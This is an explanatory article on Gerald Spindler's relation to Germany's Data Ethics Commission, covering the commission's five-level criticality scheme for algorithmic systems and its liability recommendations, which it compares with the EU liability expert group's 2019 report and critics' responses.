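# Gerald Spindler and the German Data Ethics Commission's recommendations on algorithmic systems

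## Who sat on the Data Ethics Commission, and where Spindler served instead

Germany's Data Ethics Commission (*Datenethikkommission*) was a body of sixteen experts that advised the federal government on data and algorithms in 2018 and 2019. Its final report, called the Opinion in English, contains 75 recommendations, including regulating algorithmic systems according to the harm they can do and reforming the law on liability for damage they cause. Gerald Spindler (1960–2023), a law professor at the University of Göttingen who worked on liability for artificial intelligence (AI), was not a member. The government appointed the sixteen on 18 July 2018, and Spindler is not on the list of members on the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission* page. He is also not on the list in the Opinion's executive summary, which was current as of 10 October 2019, less than two weeks before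 the members submitted their work.

The two lists differ in a single name. Andrea Voßhoff appears in 2018 and Ulrich Kelber in 2019, because the seat came with the office of Federal Commissioner for Data Protection. In *Alle meine Daten*, a speech on the finished Opinion, Kelber (2019) dated his membership from his appointment to that office in January 2019. The other fifteen names are the same on both lists, so there was no vacant seat for Spindler to fill in between. The University of Göttingen's *Chair Holder* page also suggests that Spindler was not a member, since it lists his seat on a European expert group but not one on the Data Ethics Commission.

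### One year, sixteen members

When the Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) formed a government in early 2018, they promised in their coalition agreement to set up a data ethics commission that would, within a year, give government and parliament a framework for data policy, algorithms and AI. In June the ministries of the interior and of justice drew up questions for the commission under three headings: algorithm-based prediction and decision-making, AI, and data. The members were to develop ethical guidelines to protect the individual, preserve social cohesion and promote prosperity, and to recommend action, including possible legislation. The two ministries ran the secretariat, but the members wrote their report independently.

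The Federal Ministry of the Interior's web page says the commission started work on 4 September 2018, but its press release, *Data Ethics Commission goes to work* (2018), puts the first meeting on Wednesday 5 September. The members had a little over thirteen months before they delivered the Opinion in Berlin on 23 October 2019, a date that *Datenethikkommission revisited* (Wendehorst, 2024) also gives. Kelber thought the government's questions would have kept them busy for five to ten years.

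The co-chairs were Christiane Wendehorst, professor of civil law in Vienna and president of the European Law Institute, and Christiane Woopen, professor of medical ethics in Cologne. Four more members were law professors: Dirk Heckmann, Mario Martini, Rolf Schwartmann and Thomas Wischmeyer. Paul Nemitz came from the European Commission's department for justice and consumers. Judith Simon taught the ethics of information technology in Hamburg, and Johanna Haberer was a professor of Christian media studies at a theological institute. The technical members were Sabine Sachweh, a software engineer; Wolfgang Wahlster, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence; and Christin Schäfer, founder of a data science company. Marit Hansen, data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, joined the federal commissioner as a second regulator. Dieter Kempf was president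 of the Federation of German Industries, and Klaus Müller ran the federation of consumer organisations.

Hansen later described the commission's work from the inside in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*, published in the journal FIfF-Kommunikation (2020). She wrote that only a few members had thorough training in ethics, despite the commission's name. Lawyers outnumbered members from any other discipline, which she found consistent with the mandate, and considerably fewer members worked with information technology. Members from different fields used the same words for different things, and the one-year deadline left little time to sort that out. A liability specialist would have fitted in among so many lawyers, but of the law professors on the commission, only Wendehorst and Schwartmann held posts in civil law, which includes the duty to pay compensation.

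The members met in closed session for two days every month, unpaid and alongside their regular jobs, and towards the end they argued late into the evening. According to Hansen, they agreed quickly on abstract principles but disagreed once they looked at details, so they worked through concrete scenarios and based the recommendations on those. In July 2019 they spent several days on the drafts at a retreat. They also held two public events, a conference in February 2019 on self-determination in the age of AI and a round table in May, and exchanged views with other advisory bodies, including the German parliament's inquiry commission on AI.

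All sixteen members adopted the 75 recommendations by consensus, including the president of the industry federation and the head of the consumer federation. The recommendations carry no individual signatures, so it is hard to trace an idea in the Opinion even to a particular member.

Spindler could have contributed to the Data Ethics Commission's work without being a member, since the Commission heard other experts on particular topics at some of its meetings. Hansen mentions these hearings but does not name the experts, and the executive summary has neither a list of them nor a bibliography. It is therefore unknown whether Spindler was among them or whether the full 240-page Opinion cites his writings. Either would be unsurprising for a scholar of his standing.

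### Spindler's work and his European seat

Spindler studied law and economics in Frankfurt, Hagen, Geneva and Lausanne. He took his doctorate in 1993 with a comparative study of the law of company groups and finished a second major work, on the organisational duties of companies, in 1996. After teaching in Bielefeld and Dresden, he came to Göttingen in 1997, where he held the chair of civil law, commercial and economic law, comparative law, and multimedia and telecommunications law. He published more than 100 articles, edited a leading German review of internet and telecommunications law, and was for several years vice-chairman of the German Society of Law and Information Science. He died on 11 September 2023, aged 62. The Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law's *In remembrance of Gerald Spindler* (2023) describes his expertise as ranging from corporate and capital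 markets law to copyright and e-commerce.

According to the University of Göttingen, he also advised German and European lawmakers on questions of the information society, including the EU's directive on electronic commerce. He did not sit on the Data Ethics Commission, but in the same period he did comparable policy work for another client.

That client was the European Commission, the EU's executive. Göttingen loosely calls the group he served on the "EU High Level Expert Group on Legal Issues of New Technologies", a name easily confused with the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. That was a separate European Commission panel on ethics, which issued the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* on 9 April 2019, according to a survey of such frameworks by Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC (*Artificial intelligence Australia's ethics framework*). Spindler's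 group, which dealt with compensation for harm, was officially the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies – New Technologies Formation ("EU liability expert group" for short). The last part of the official name distinguishes it from the Expert Group's other formation, which covered product liability.

The European Commission established the New Technologies Formation in March 2018, about four months before Germany appointed the sixteen members of its Data Ethics Commission. A&O Shearman's *European Commission Publishes Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a law firm's notice, describes the group's task as examining the EU's existing liability regimes and recommending changes to suit new technologies. The notice is dated 21 November 2019, so the European report came out within about a month of the Data Ethics Commission's Opinion. The group was independent, like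 the Data Ethics Commission. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) carries a notice that it reflects only its authors' views and does not bind the European Commission.

CR-online's *Expert Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence in the EU* lists the group's fifteen members by name and country. They came from Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, and one also had an affiliation in the United States. Spindler and Georg Borges are listed for Germany. The law firm Cooley and the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid attended as observers from the product liability formation.

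The last name on the list is Christiane Wendehorst, who appears under both Austria and Germany. She is the only person who sat on both bodies, and for more than a year she co-chaired one while serving on the other. She is the one documented personal link between Spindler and the Data Ethics Commission, though the importance of that link is easy to overstate. She may well have carried ideas between the two bodies, in either direction. The two documents use almost the same words on one point, liability for machines that do the work of human helpers. The Data Ethics Commission also advised the German government to consider "innovative liability concepts currently being developed at European level", so its members knew that others were working on the subject.

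None of this shows that Spindler in particular influenced the Opinion. He was one of fifteen people who wrote a joint report, which does not attribute its findings to individual members. Wendehorst could have written the shared wording, taken it from any of her fourteen colleagues, or brought it from the German body to the European one. Her membership of both is enough to explain the resemblance. Evidence of Spindler's influence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a draft, a citation or a colleague's recollection.

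### Four kinds of liability

Both bodies asked who should pay when a system that acts with some independence causes harm, and both used the same legal concepts. Liability here means a duty to pay compensation, not criminal punishment or an administrative fine. A parcel company that sends out delivery robots can illustrate each of the four kinds of liability that matter here.

**Fault-based liability** is a duty to pay for harm caused intentionally or carelessly. Suppose the company knows that a robot's camera is broken, sends the robot out anyway, and it knocks down a pedestrian. The company must pay because it was careless. If it had serviced the robot properly and had no reason to expect the accident, the claim would fail. The pedestrian often has trouble proving the claim, because the evidence of what went wrong may be in software that only the company or the manufacturer can read.

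**Strict liability** makes someone liable for harm whether or not they were careless. If the law imposed it on delivery robots, the company would have to pay the injured pedestrian even if it had maintained the machine perfectly. Car owners in Germany have long been subject to a similar rule. The usual reason for it is that some activities are useful enough to permit but dangerous however carefully they are done, so whoever runs the activity and profits from it should pay for the accidents. Strict liability is a heavy burden, and lawmakers normally reserve it for particular sources of danger.

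**Vicarious liability** makes a principal liable for a helper's conduct. If a company's human courier carelessly drops a customer's television on the stairs, the company owes the customer compensation even if its managers did nothing wrong. Under Section 278 of the German Civil Code, which the Opinion cites, someone who uses other people to perform an obligation is responsible for their fault as for his own. If a robot drops the television instead, the customer's loss is the same, but a machine cannot be careless in the legal sense, so it is doubtful whether there is any fault for which the company could be liable.

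Product liability falls on the producer, not the operator (the person or organisation that uses the system). If a robot leaves the factory with defective brakes and injures someone, the manufacturer must pay, and the victim need not prove that anyone at the factory was careless. It resembles strict liability in that respect, and lawyers often class it as such, but it requires a defect. If a robot injures someone but was as safe as the public was entitled to expect, the producer owes nothing under product liability.

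The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies pointed out that EU law had harmonised only producers' liability for defective products, through the Product Liability Directive, and had left nearly all other liability rules to the member states. A German advisory body and a European one could therefore both usefully work on the same problem at the same time. Germany could change its Civil Code on its own, but it needed the EU to change the rules for producers. On 23 October 2024, the EU replaced the 1985 directive then in force with Directive 2024/2853. In *Stellungnahme*, a written opinion on the Bundestag's website, Schmidt-Kessel discusses the new directive and Germany's plans for implementing it.

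## The five-level scheme for regulating algorithmic systems

Recommendations 36 to 44 of the Opinion are about preventing harm, whereas liability law deals with harm after it has happened. The recommendations follow the principle that the more harm an algorithmic system could do, the stricter the requirements on it should be and the further regulators should be able to intervene. To apply this principle, lawmakers need a way to judge how much harm a system could do and a set of rules to match.

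### Criticality

The Data Ethics Commission called a system's potential for harm its criticality. An assessor judges it by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

Severity depends on which legally protected rights and interests are at risk, such as life and physical integrity, privacy, or freedom from discrimination. It also depends on how badly an individual could suffer (including non-material harm that is hard to value in money), how many people the system affects, and the total damage. Harm to society counts separately because it can exceed the sum of what individuals suffer. If every large employer screened applicants with the same program, a flaw in it could shut some people out of the labour market altogether, which is worse than several unrelated rejections.

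The likelihood of harm depends on how large a part the algorithm plays in the decision, how complex the decision is, what effects it has and whether anyone can reverse them. Reversibility seems to fit better under severity, but its placement matters little because likelihood and severity are judged together. The members thought both likelihood and severity could also depend on whether the state or a private company runs the system and, for a company, how much market power it has, presumably because people cannot easily avoid a public authority or a dominant firm.

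Bitkom (2020), the association of Germany's digital industry, objected that the scheme seemed to be based only on the abstract potential for harm and not on its probability. That is a misreading, since likelihood is one of the two parts of the definition. The names of the five levels may have encouraged this misreading, because they include only the phrase "potential for harm".

In recommendation 37, the members left it to the legislature to weight and combine these factors. They recommended that it write a single assessment scheme for all algorithmic systems, based on the Opinion's general principles of human dignity, self-determination, privacy, security, democracy, justice and solidarity, and sustainability.

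Recommendation 36 extends the assessment beyond the program to the whole "sociotechnical system", which includes the training data, the people who build and use the software, the setting in which they use it, and later corrections. An image-recognition program used to sort holiday photographs would therefore differ in criticality from the same program used to pick suspects out of a crowd. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024), a paper on ways of classifying AI systems, uses the German proposal (which it misdates to 2018) as its model of a "Ladder", a scheme that sorts use cases by risk.

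### How much the machine decides

The Data Ethics Commission distinguished three degrees of algorithmic involvement in a decision. An *algorithm-based* decision is a human decision that relies wholly or partly on information from an algorithm. In an *algorithm-driven* decision, a human still decides, but the system's output limits that person's real freedom to decide otherwise. An *algorithm-determined* decision takes effect automatically, and no human considers the individual case.

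The distinction matters to the assessment because a person who really decides may catch a mistake before it does damage. But the members argued that, in practice, systems that merely advise or steer a human may influence people's lives almost as much as fully automated ones. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions. The members wanted extra safeguards for algorithm-based and algorithm-driven decisions too, and more flexible, risk-adapted rules in place of Article 22's prohibition.

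### The five levels

The Opinion presents the levels as a pyramid. Level 1, the wide base, contains applications with "zero or negligible" potential for harm. They need no special oversight and have to meet only the same quality requirements as products without algorithms. The one exception is that, at every level, operators should have to label a system if people might mistake it for a human in an ethically problematic way.

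The full Opinion's example of Level 1 is the algorithm in a drinks machine, which Recommendation 39 places there because it needs no special rules. The example became the best-known target of the industry's criticism. Bitkom complained that Germany would not build trust in digital applications if even a drinks machine's algorithm was said to have a potential for harm, and warned, contrary to the recommendation, that washing machines and vending machines would need regulation. Elsewhere in the same response, Bitkom acknowledged that a drinks machine would need no special rules and made the better argument that using one as the benchmark for a harmless system may lead readers to conclude that anything more dangerous needs supervision.

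**Level 2** covers applications with "some" potential for harm and is the first level with specific regulation. Operators should have to disclose that they use an algorithmic system, and to produce and publish a risk assessment. The assessment would examine the data and the logic of the model, its error rates (overall or for particular groups), and the risks to privacy, self-determination, bodily and personal integrity, property and equal treatment. Lawmakers could add duties to give information to regulators, rights of access for the people affected, and checks once the system is in use.

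According to Bitkom, the Opinion gives the example of an online shop that adjusts prices to supply and demand without personalising them. The potential for harm is mostly low but above the threshold of relevance, because such pricing can conceal discrimination. Bitkom thought it excessive to regulate on this basis. It also pointed out that risk assessments cost small firms and start-ups relatively more than large ones, and that they eventually become redundant for well-tried procedures.

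The German wording partly supports the complaint that the threshold is vague. The English summary uses "negligible" where the German text of recommendation 39 uses *gering* ("low"), and the potential for harm in the Level 2 pricing example is also mostly *gering*. A company with a low-risk product could not tell from that word alone whether it had to publish anything.

At **Level 3**, for applications with "regular or significant" potential for harm, licensing may also be justified. The operator would then need approval before using the system, much as a manufacturer does before selling a medicine. Recommendation 54 also mentions a milder alternative, a preliminary check by a supervisory body. Clifford Chance's *Gutachten der Datenethikkommission zum Umgang mit Daten und algorithmischen Systemen* (2019), a broadly welcoming summary for clients, singles out these prior checks as an example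 of the approach and leaves it to lawmakers to turn the ideas into workable requirements.

**Level 4** applications have "serious" potential for harm. Their operators might have to publish the factors in the calculation and their weights, the data used, and the decision-making model. Regulators might also require a live interface to monitor the system continuously. For Level 4 systems used by the state, the members suggested considering an unconditional right of access to certain information, even for people the system does not affect.

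Bitkom understandably found Levels 3 and 4 especially hard to tell apart. The recommendations contain no numerical threshold or other test for when "significant" harm becomes "serious", although the difference has considerable consequences for the operator.

**Level 5** is for applications with an "untenable" potential for harm, which lawmakers should ban completely or in part. Recommendation 42 gives no examples. Recommendation 1, in the chapter on data, lists practices that the members considered ethically indefensible, including total surveillance and the targeted exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Systems built for such purposes would be obvious candidates for Level 5.

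Even when a system's level is clear, the scheme mostly gives lawmakers options rather than fixed rules. Level 2 systems "can and should" have rules as needed, licensing at Level 3 "may be justified", and a live interface at Level 4 "may" be necessary. Only the ban at Level 5 is unconditional.

### A credit score on the pyramid

Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applicants. Recommendations 36 to 44 do not assign credit scoring to a level, so any level chosen for this software is only an illustration.

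The assessor would first list the parts of the system: the old loan records the developers trained it on, the staff who read the scores, and the procedure for complaints. The assessor would then consider how severe the harm could be. Applicants' finances, privacy and protection against discrimination are at risk, though not their lives. Someone refused a loan might lose a home. A small bank affects a few thousand people, whereas a credit agency that sells scores to most banks affects millions. If the agency's model marked down everyone in a poor district, the local economy could suffer as well.

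To judge the likelihood of harm, the assessor would look at how the bank uses the score. If a loan officer considers it alongside payslips and an interview, the decision is algorithm-based. If the bank requires a written justification for every departure from the score, and officers seldom write one, the decision is algorithm-driven. If the bank's website immediately rejects applicants based on the score, the decision is algorithm-determined. A rejected applicant can try another bank, so the harm is partly reversible unless the other banks buy the same score.

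The small bank with the attentive loan officer might come out at Level 2. The dominant agency whose scores trigger automatic refusals would more plausibly be at Level 3, or arguably Level 4, even if the two used identical mathematics. Both would have to disclose their use of scoring and publish error rates, and the agency might also need a licence. An applicant scored by either could ask how the system works in general and, in some cases, why it produced that particular result.

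Bitkom argued that risk assessments should compare an algorithm's risks with those of deciding without it, since people make mistakes and discriminate too. The Data Ethics Commission's list of factors does not include this comparison, so a scoring system that discriminated less than the loan officers it replaced could still end up at Level 3. The omission would do little harm at Level 2, where operators mainly have documentation and disclosure duties. It is more serious where regulators can refuse a licence, since they might keep out a system that would have improved on human decisions.

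### A European regulation for more than AI

In recommendation 43, the members proposed enacting the scheme through an EU Regulation on Algorithmic Systems (EU-ASR), which would apply directly in every member state, rather than having Germany enact it alone. The regulation would cover more than AI, which they regarded as only one variant of an algorithmic system, with much the same ethical and legal problems as the others. The Opinion's definition of AI, which Clifford Chance quotes, refers to complex processing that in a sense imitates human intelligence. A short credit-scoring formula that a statistician wrote by hand would hardly count as AI, yet it could be just as unfair to an applicant. Bitkom objected that this broad scope was vague, because the Opinion proposed to regulate "algorithmic systems" without first defining the term.

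The general regulation would set rules for every industry on the permissibility and design of systems, transparency, the rights of affected people, technical and organisational safeguards, and supervision. EU and national laws for particular sectors would add detail, again graded by criticality. For example, the general law might require a lender to publish its error rates, while banking rules would specify which rates were acceptable. Authorities that already know a sector would do most of the supervision, with technical and legal help from a new national centre of competence for algorithmic systems.

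The EU would also have to distinguish the new regulation from the GDPR, which protects people when their personal data is processed. An algorithmic system can injure or discriminate against someone without processing personal data. For example, a delivery robot can run over a pedestrian's foot without identifying the pedestrian. Where a system does process personal data, both laws would apply, and Bitkom feared that they would duplicate and contradict each other. It wanted lawmakers to assess risks sector by sector and opposed general rules for all industries.

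Some scholars shared part of that concern. Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019) collected first reactions from five of them. Matthias Kettemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research called the graduated system of oversight innovative and important, but warned that a regulation for all sectors might remain very abstract. The federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) had no such reservations. In its *Handlungsempfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*, it asked the federal government to press for the regulation, with general rules to which sector laws would add detail. Its support is not independent, since its head, Klaus Müller, was one of the sixteen members who adopted the Opinion.

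### Who would do the classifying?

On the day the Opinion appeared, Bitkom (2019) said in a press release that the Commission had put nearly all algorithms under general suspicion. Its president, Achim Berg, named route planning, weather forecasts and music recommendations as everyday uses that very rarely endanger anyone. The pyramid's wide base was meant for such uses. But Bitkom also said that nobody could carry out a risk assessment for every single algorithm, and this objection is harder to dismiss. Level 1 systems are free of special duties, but someone first has to establish that they are at Level 1. If developers adapt an algorithm for a second purpose and then combine it with others for a third, it may need a new assessment each time.

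Christian Grimme, an information systems researcher in Münster, considered the approach valid but asked Science Media Center who would set the levels, whether the process would be democratically legitimate, and whether inspectors should examine the algorithm or the data from which it learned. Under the recommendations, an elected legislature would write the criteria and inspectors would examine both the algorithm and the data, but the recommendations leave open who would classify an individual system. Wendehorst later described the classification as "verifiable", which suggests that someone could check it but does not identify who would make it.

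Bitkom proposed three tiers instead of five. The law would expressly permit scenarios that are generally harmless and prohibit those that are generally critical, preferably with a date for reviewing the ban. Everything in between would be allowed if the operator took adequate technical and organisational precautions, and a company that followed its industry's code of conduct would be treated as if its system were harmless. This would spare many firms an individual assessment, eliminate licensing, and leave much of the middle tier to rules that industry helps to write. The proposal reduces the problem of vague thresholds but does not solve it, because someone would still have to draw the boundaries between the tiers.

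Tobias Matzner, a professor of media, algorithms and society in Paderborn, worried, by contrast, that five levels were too few. He told Science Media Center that the risk-based approach was sensible, but he doubted whether five simple levels could capture differences in data, context, users and affected people. He noted that the commission itself had gone beyond the pyramid by setting special requirements for the courts and for media intermediaries, such as social networks. Anne Riechert, a professor of data protection law in Frankfurt, called the scheme a sensible, detailed concept for practical use because it did not treat every system alike.

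A level also measures only how much harm a system might do, not whether it works well or deserves trust. In the subtitle of their white paper *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel describe criticality as a necessary but not sufficient component of trustworthiness.

In 2024 Wendehorst reviewed whether the recommendations needed an update. She concluded that lawmakers had addressed the overwhelming majority in some form, though mostly at EU level. In Germany she saw action almost only where interest groups applied considerable pressure. She also said that the EU legislature had used the criticality pyramid as a guide when it drafted the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. As co-chair she was judging her own work, so her claim of influence needs support from other sources. She found that later developments had made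 nearly all the recommendations out of date, and that the government would have to mark them as done or reword them substantially. She did not favour repeating the exercise, and thought that a new commission would need a largely new mandate and more social scientists.

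## The liability recommendations beside the EU report that Spindler co-wrote

Recommendations 72 to 75, the last in the Opinion, deal with who should pay for damage caused by algorithmic systems. They fit on one page of the executive summary. The EU liability expert group, to which Spindler belonged, wrote 34 joint findings on the same subject, with reasons and worked examples.

In recommendation 72, the Data Ethics Commission called liability for damages a vital part of any ethically sound framework for algorithmic systems, alongside criminal responsibility and administrative penalties. The members thought such systems strained current law because they are complex, keep changing and act with growing "autonomy" (their quotation marks). They recommended reviewing the existing rules thoroughly and revising them where necessary, and advised against limiting the review to a narrowly defined technology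 such as machine learning or AI. They likewise wanted the proposed EU regulation to cover more than AI.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies reached a similar conclusion. It found that national laws already gave victims at least basic protection, but that some might still go uncompensated because nobody could see inside a system, predict its behaviour or tell which firm's component had failed. In a position paper on liability for AI, Bitkom (2020) saw no gaps in the existing rules. It argued that AI posed no increased danger, avoided human weaknesses such as slow reactions, and mostly assisted people who could correct its errors before they caused harm. The last argument depended on how companies used AI in 2020 and does not cover a patient harmed by a surgical robot that malfunctions faster than anyone can intervene.

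In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the Italian legal scholars Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) objected that the European report was too broad, because "AI and other emerging digital technologies" covers too many different things for one set of rules. Doctors, financial intermediaries and car owners are already subject to different liability rules, and they saw no reason to change that when such people use AI. They wanted lawmakers to proceed one class of application at a time, as the EU has done with drones. Recommendation 72 is even broader, but it calls for a review, which can still lead to narrow rules. The members of the Data Ethics Commission expected that result, since in recommendation 75 they asked lawmakers to find the most suitable regime for each type of product, digital content and service.

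### The electronic person

If a machine acts so independently that no human is to blame for the harm it causes, the law could make the machine itself liable for compensation. The European Parliament made this idea prominent in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for robots, possibly an "electronic personality".

In recommendation 73, the Data Ethics Commission advised against pursuing the proposal. Some supporters base it on a supposed equivalence between humans and machines, which the Commission considered ethically indefensible. Others are in effect proposing a new type of company, which the Commission thought would solve none of the actual problems.

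The recommendation leaves the second reason unexplained, but the EU liability expert group explained it. Compensation has to come out of someone's assets, so a self-driving car that was liable for its own accidents would need somebody to provide it with money or insurance. If the car had too little, its victims would try to sue whoever profited from it, much as creditors of a company with no assets go after its owners. If it had enough to pay what existing law already requires, its legal personality would be a formality. The group concluded that people or companies can generally be held responsible for the harm that even fully autonomous technology causes. It was more reserved about the ethics than the German body, noting only that legal personality might raise ethical issues. It took no position on whether an AI could sit on a company's board.

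Bertolini and Episcopo thought the group had ruled the idea out too categorically. They agreed that machines are mere objects, so the German ethical objection does not apply to their argument. They suggested that, for some applications, a registered entity with minimum capital and perhaps insurance would give victims a single party to sue. The firms that built and ran the system could hold shares in the entity, receive its income and bear the cost of liability in proportion.

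A single defendant would help a victim who cannot tell which of six firms to sue, and lawmakers can provide one by designating an existing legal person instead of creating a new one. The expert group suggested this for highly automated cars. The provider that runs the system and enters the car in a national register would be liable and would take out the insurance.

*Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, a German book on digital agents and liability, takes a middle course. It proposes treating electronic agents as representatives with partial legal capacity when they conclude contracts. For failures in carrying out a contract, it proposes liability for algorithmic helpers, which is close to recommendation 74.

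### The bank's clerk and the bank's software

Recommendation 74, the most concrete of the four, proposes that an operator who uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable for it as a principal is for the helper. The members referred "in particular" to Section 278 of the German Civil Code and gave the example of a bank that uses an autonomous system to check its customers' creditworthiness.

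Section 278 makes a principal liable for a helper's fault when the principal already owes the injured party something, usually under a contract. The principal cannot avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the helper well. The section does not clearly cover a machine's errors.

Suppose a bank refuses a customer a loan because it has confused her with a defaulter of the same name, and she loses the deposit she had paid on a house. If a clerk carelessly mixed up the files, the bank is responsible for the mistake. Under German law, it can owe her a duty of care even while they are still negotiating the loan. She would still have to show that the mistake cost her the deposit.

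If software mixed up the files, she would have to look for a failing in the bank's own conduct, such as buying an unsuitable system, not testing it or ignoring earlier complaints. A bank that had done everything properly could argue that it owed her nothing. If that argument succeeded, the bank would have escaped liability by replacing the clerk with software. Recommendation 74 would close this gap by making the bank liable "to at least the same extent" as for an employee, which leaves room for stricter rules.

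The bank would not have to pay if the customer was in fact a poor risk, because the software would have made no mistake. The answer is less clear if the software rejected her because of a statistical pattern that no clerk would have noticed. Recommendation 74 has no test for whether a machine has performed badly.

The EU liability expert group's finding 18 has almost the same wording as the German recommendation, but finding 19 adds a benchmark. Courts should apply the standard for human helpers until machines outperform people, and then compare the machine with similar technology that the operator could be expected to use. In the group's example, a surgical robot that makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made has clearly committed misconduct. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, courts must ask whether the hospital should have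 bought a better robot, just as it might have needed a better X-ray machine. The experts reached no final conclusion on the benchmark and called this only the most convincing answer. The benchmark works better for surgery, where a cut can be measured, than for a credit decision, which may never be shown to be right or wrong.

Recommendation 74 helps least where the victim has no contract or similar relationship with the operator. If the bank's system mistakenly reports a stranger to a credit agency as a defaulter, Section 278 does not apply because the stranger is not a customer. Article 82 of the GDPR might still provide a claim if the bank broke data protection law. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot has no contract with the robot's operator either.

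A separate rule in German law, Section 831 of the Civil Code, also makes principals liable for helpers who injure outsiders, but a principal can escape liability by proving that it selected and supervised the helper with care. The words "in particular" leave room to extend recommendation 74 to Section 831, but treating robots and human helpers equally would then give the robot's operator the same defense. Finding 18 has the same limitation, because it leaves each country's law on vicarious liability unchanged.

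### Strict liability for operators

Recommendation 75 might have helped the pedestrian, but it is the most tentative of the four. The Data Ethics Commission thought it "highly likely" that the 1985 Product Liability Directive would need to be amended and connected to new product safety standards. It also said that changes to fault-based liability, new kinds of strict liability, or both "may" be necessary, but it did not name any machine whose operator should be strictly liable. Lawmakers would have to decide which regime suited which product or service, based partly on the system's criticality, and should consider the concepts then being developed at European level.

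The EU liability expert group gave examples of technologies for which it considered strict liability appropriate, such as those that operate in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm. At the time, these were mainly vehicles, drones and other machines, like delivery and cleaning robots, that exceed a certain weight and speed and operate where they could endanger others. The group did not think novelty alone justified strict liability. It wanted the law to treat victims of comparable dangers alike, and lawmakers had introduced strict liability for trains and motor vehicles long before AI.

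By the same reasoning, the group would generally have left out smart home appliances and stationary robots in hospitals and factories. Stationary robots endanger few people, and those people usually have other protection, patients through their contracts and factory staff through workers' compensation. But if a factory's transport robot malfunctioned, left the building and ran into a passer-by, the factory should pay even if nobody was careless.

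The group also discussed at length whether strict liability should fall on the owner or user of a machine or on its producer. The owner of a self-driving car decides when and where to use it, but the company that updates its software and maps may have more influence on whether it crashes. The group therefore defined the operator as the person who controls the risk and who benefits from the operation. It distinguished a frontend operator, such as the car's owner, from a backend operator, such as the company providing continuous support, and recommended that whichever has more control over the risk be strictly liable.

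Fault-based liability would remain alongside strict liability. Operators should have to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. If a retailer keeps its delivery drones flying in a storm that was forecast, and one falls on a passer-by, the retailer may be liable both for the inherent risk of drones and for its own carelessness. As the group noted, strict liability typically covers physical harm to people or property and not purely financial loss. The bank's customer in the Opinion's example would therefore still need recommendation 74.

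Bertolini and Episcopo found the division between high and low risk circular, because the group did not specify when harm was severe or frequent enough to count as high risk. They also saw little sense in distinguishing public from private places, since a smart home device could set fire to a house and kill guests who had never accepted the risk. They did not see why movement should matter either, when trading or diagnostic software can do serious damage without moving. The fire is a strong example because the guests' families could claim against the producer if the device was defective, but without a provable defect they would have to show that someone had been careless.

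They also objected that there is often too little data to measure the risks of a new technology. A possible reply comes from the German legal scholar Zech, who argues that strict liability can be a sensible way to steer technology under uncertainty, when the people involved know different things about a technology and the available knowledge is limited. On this view, a lack of data is a reason for strict liability, because an operator who must pay for whatever goes wrong has a reason to investigate the risks. But this does not resolve the complaint about legal certainty, because a company still needs to know, before it deploys a robot, which rule applies. It could look this up in a statutory list of machines, though Bertolini and Episcopo noted that such a list would make the general test superfluous.

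Their other main objection was that the group had added possible defendants when victims needed fewer. After a crash, an injured person might have claims against the producer, the backend operator, the owner and the driver. The group's answer was that when several parties are liable for the same damage, the victim can usually demand the full sum from any one of them, and that party can then recover shares from the others. This simplifies the victim's claim, but Bertolini and Episcopo pointed out that the victim may sue the weakest party, such as a private car owner, who lacks the money or incentive to pursue a manufacturer.

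### Software, updates and the producer

The expert group was also more specific about what was wrong with the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which the EU has since replaced. The directive was written for physical goods that left the producer's control when sold. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product, and the producer was not liable for defects that a later update introduced. Most member states also allowed a development risk defence, which freed a producer from liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect.

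The EU liability expert group wanted producers to be strictly liable for defects in both physical and digital products, including defects that arose after the sale, as long as the producer still controlled the updates. If an update disabled a delivery robot's brakes two years after purchase, the manufacturer would be liable even though the brakes had worked on the day of sale. The same would apply if it failed to supply a security update that it was obliged to provide.

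Finding 14 rules out the development risk defence altogether, but the group's explanation rules it out only where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur. The difference matters little for a system that continues to learn after sale, since its producer knows that it may behave in unexpected ways. For other products, the two versions could lead to different results.

### Logs and the burden of proof

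A victim who cannot prove what happened gains little from even a generous liability rule. The four German liability recommendations do not address proof, but recommendation 50, in the chapter's section on regulatory instruments, would require operators of sensitive applications to log the program runs of software that may cause lasting harm. It would also require descriptions of data and models that inspectors can understand. The association Bitkom objected in its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020) that this would take a great deal of time and resources and that systems could be made traceable in other ways.

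The EU liability expert group placed the logging duty on producers and intended the records to help victims. It recommended that producers build in logging where the information is typically essential for explaining an accident and where logging is proportionate, given its cost, the risk and the effect on other people's rights. The group favoured logs for self-driving cars, which can cause fatal accidents and are already expensive. It opposed them for an AI-equipped doll because they would record a child's conversations.

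If the log is missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court should presume that it would have proved what the victim claims, unless the other side shows otherwise. The group gave the example of two self-driving cars that exchange radio signals to settle which enters a lane first. If they collide and the owner of one refuses to hand over its data, the court would presume that her car signalled the other to go first but went ahead anyway. If her car had never recorded such signals, she would still have to compensate the victim, but could recover the money from the producer.

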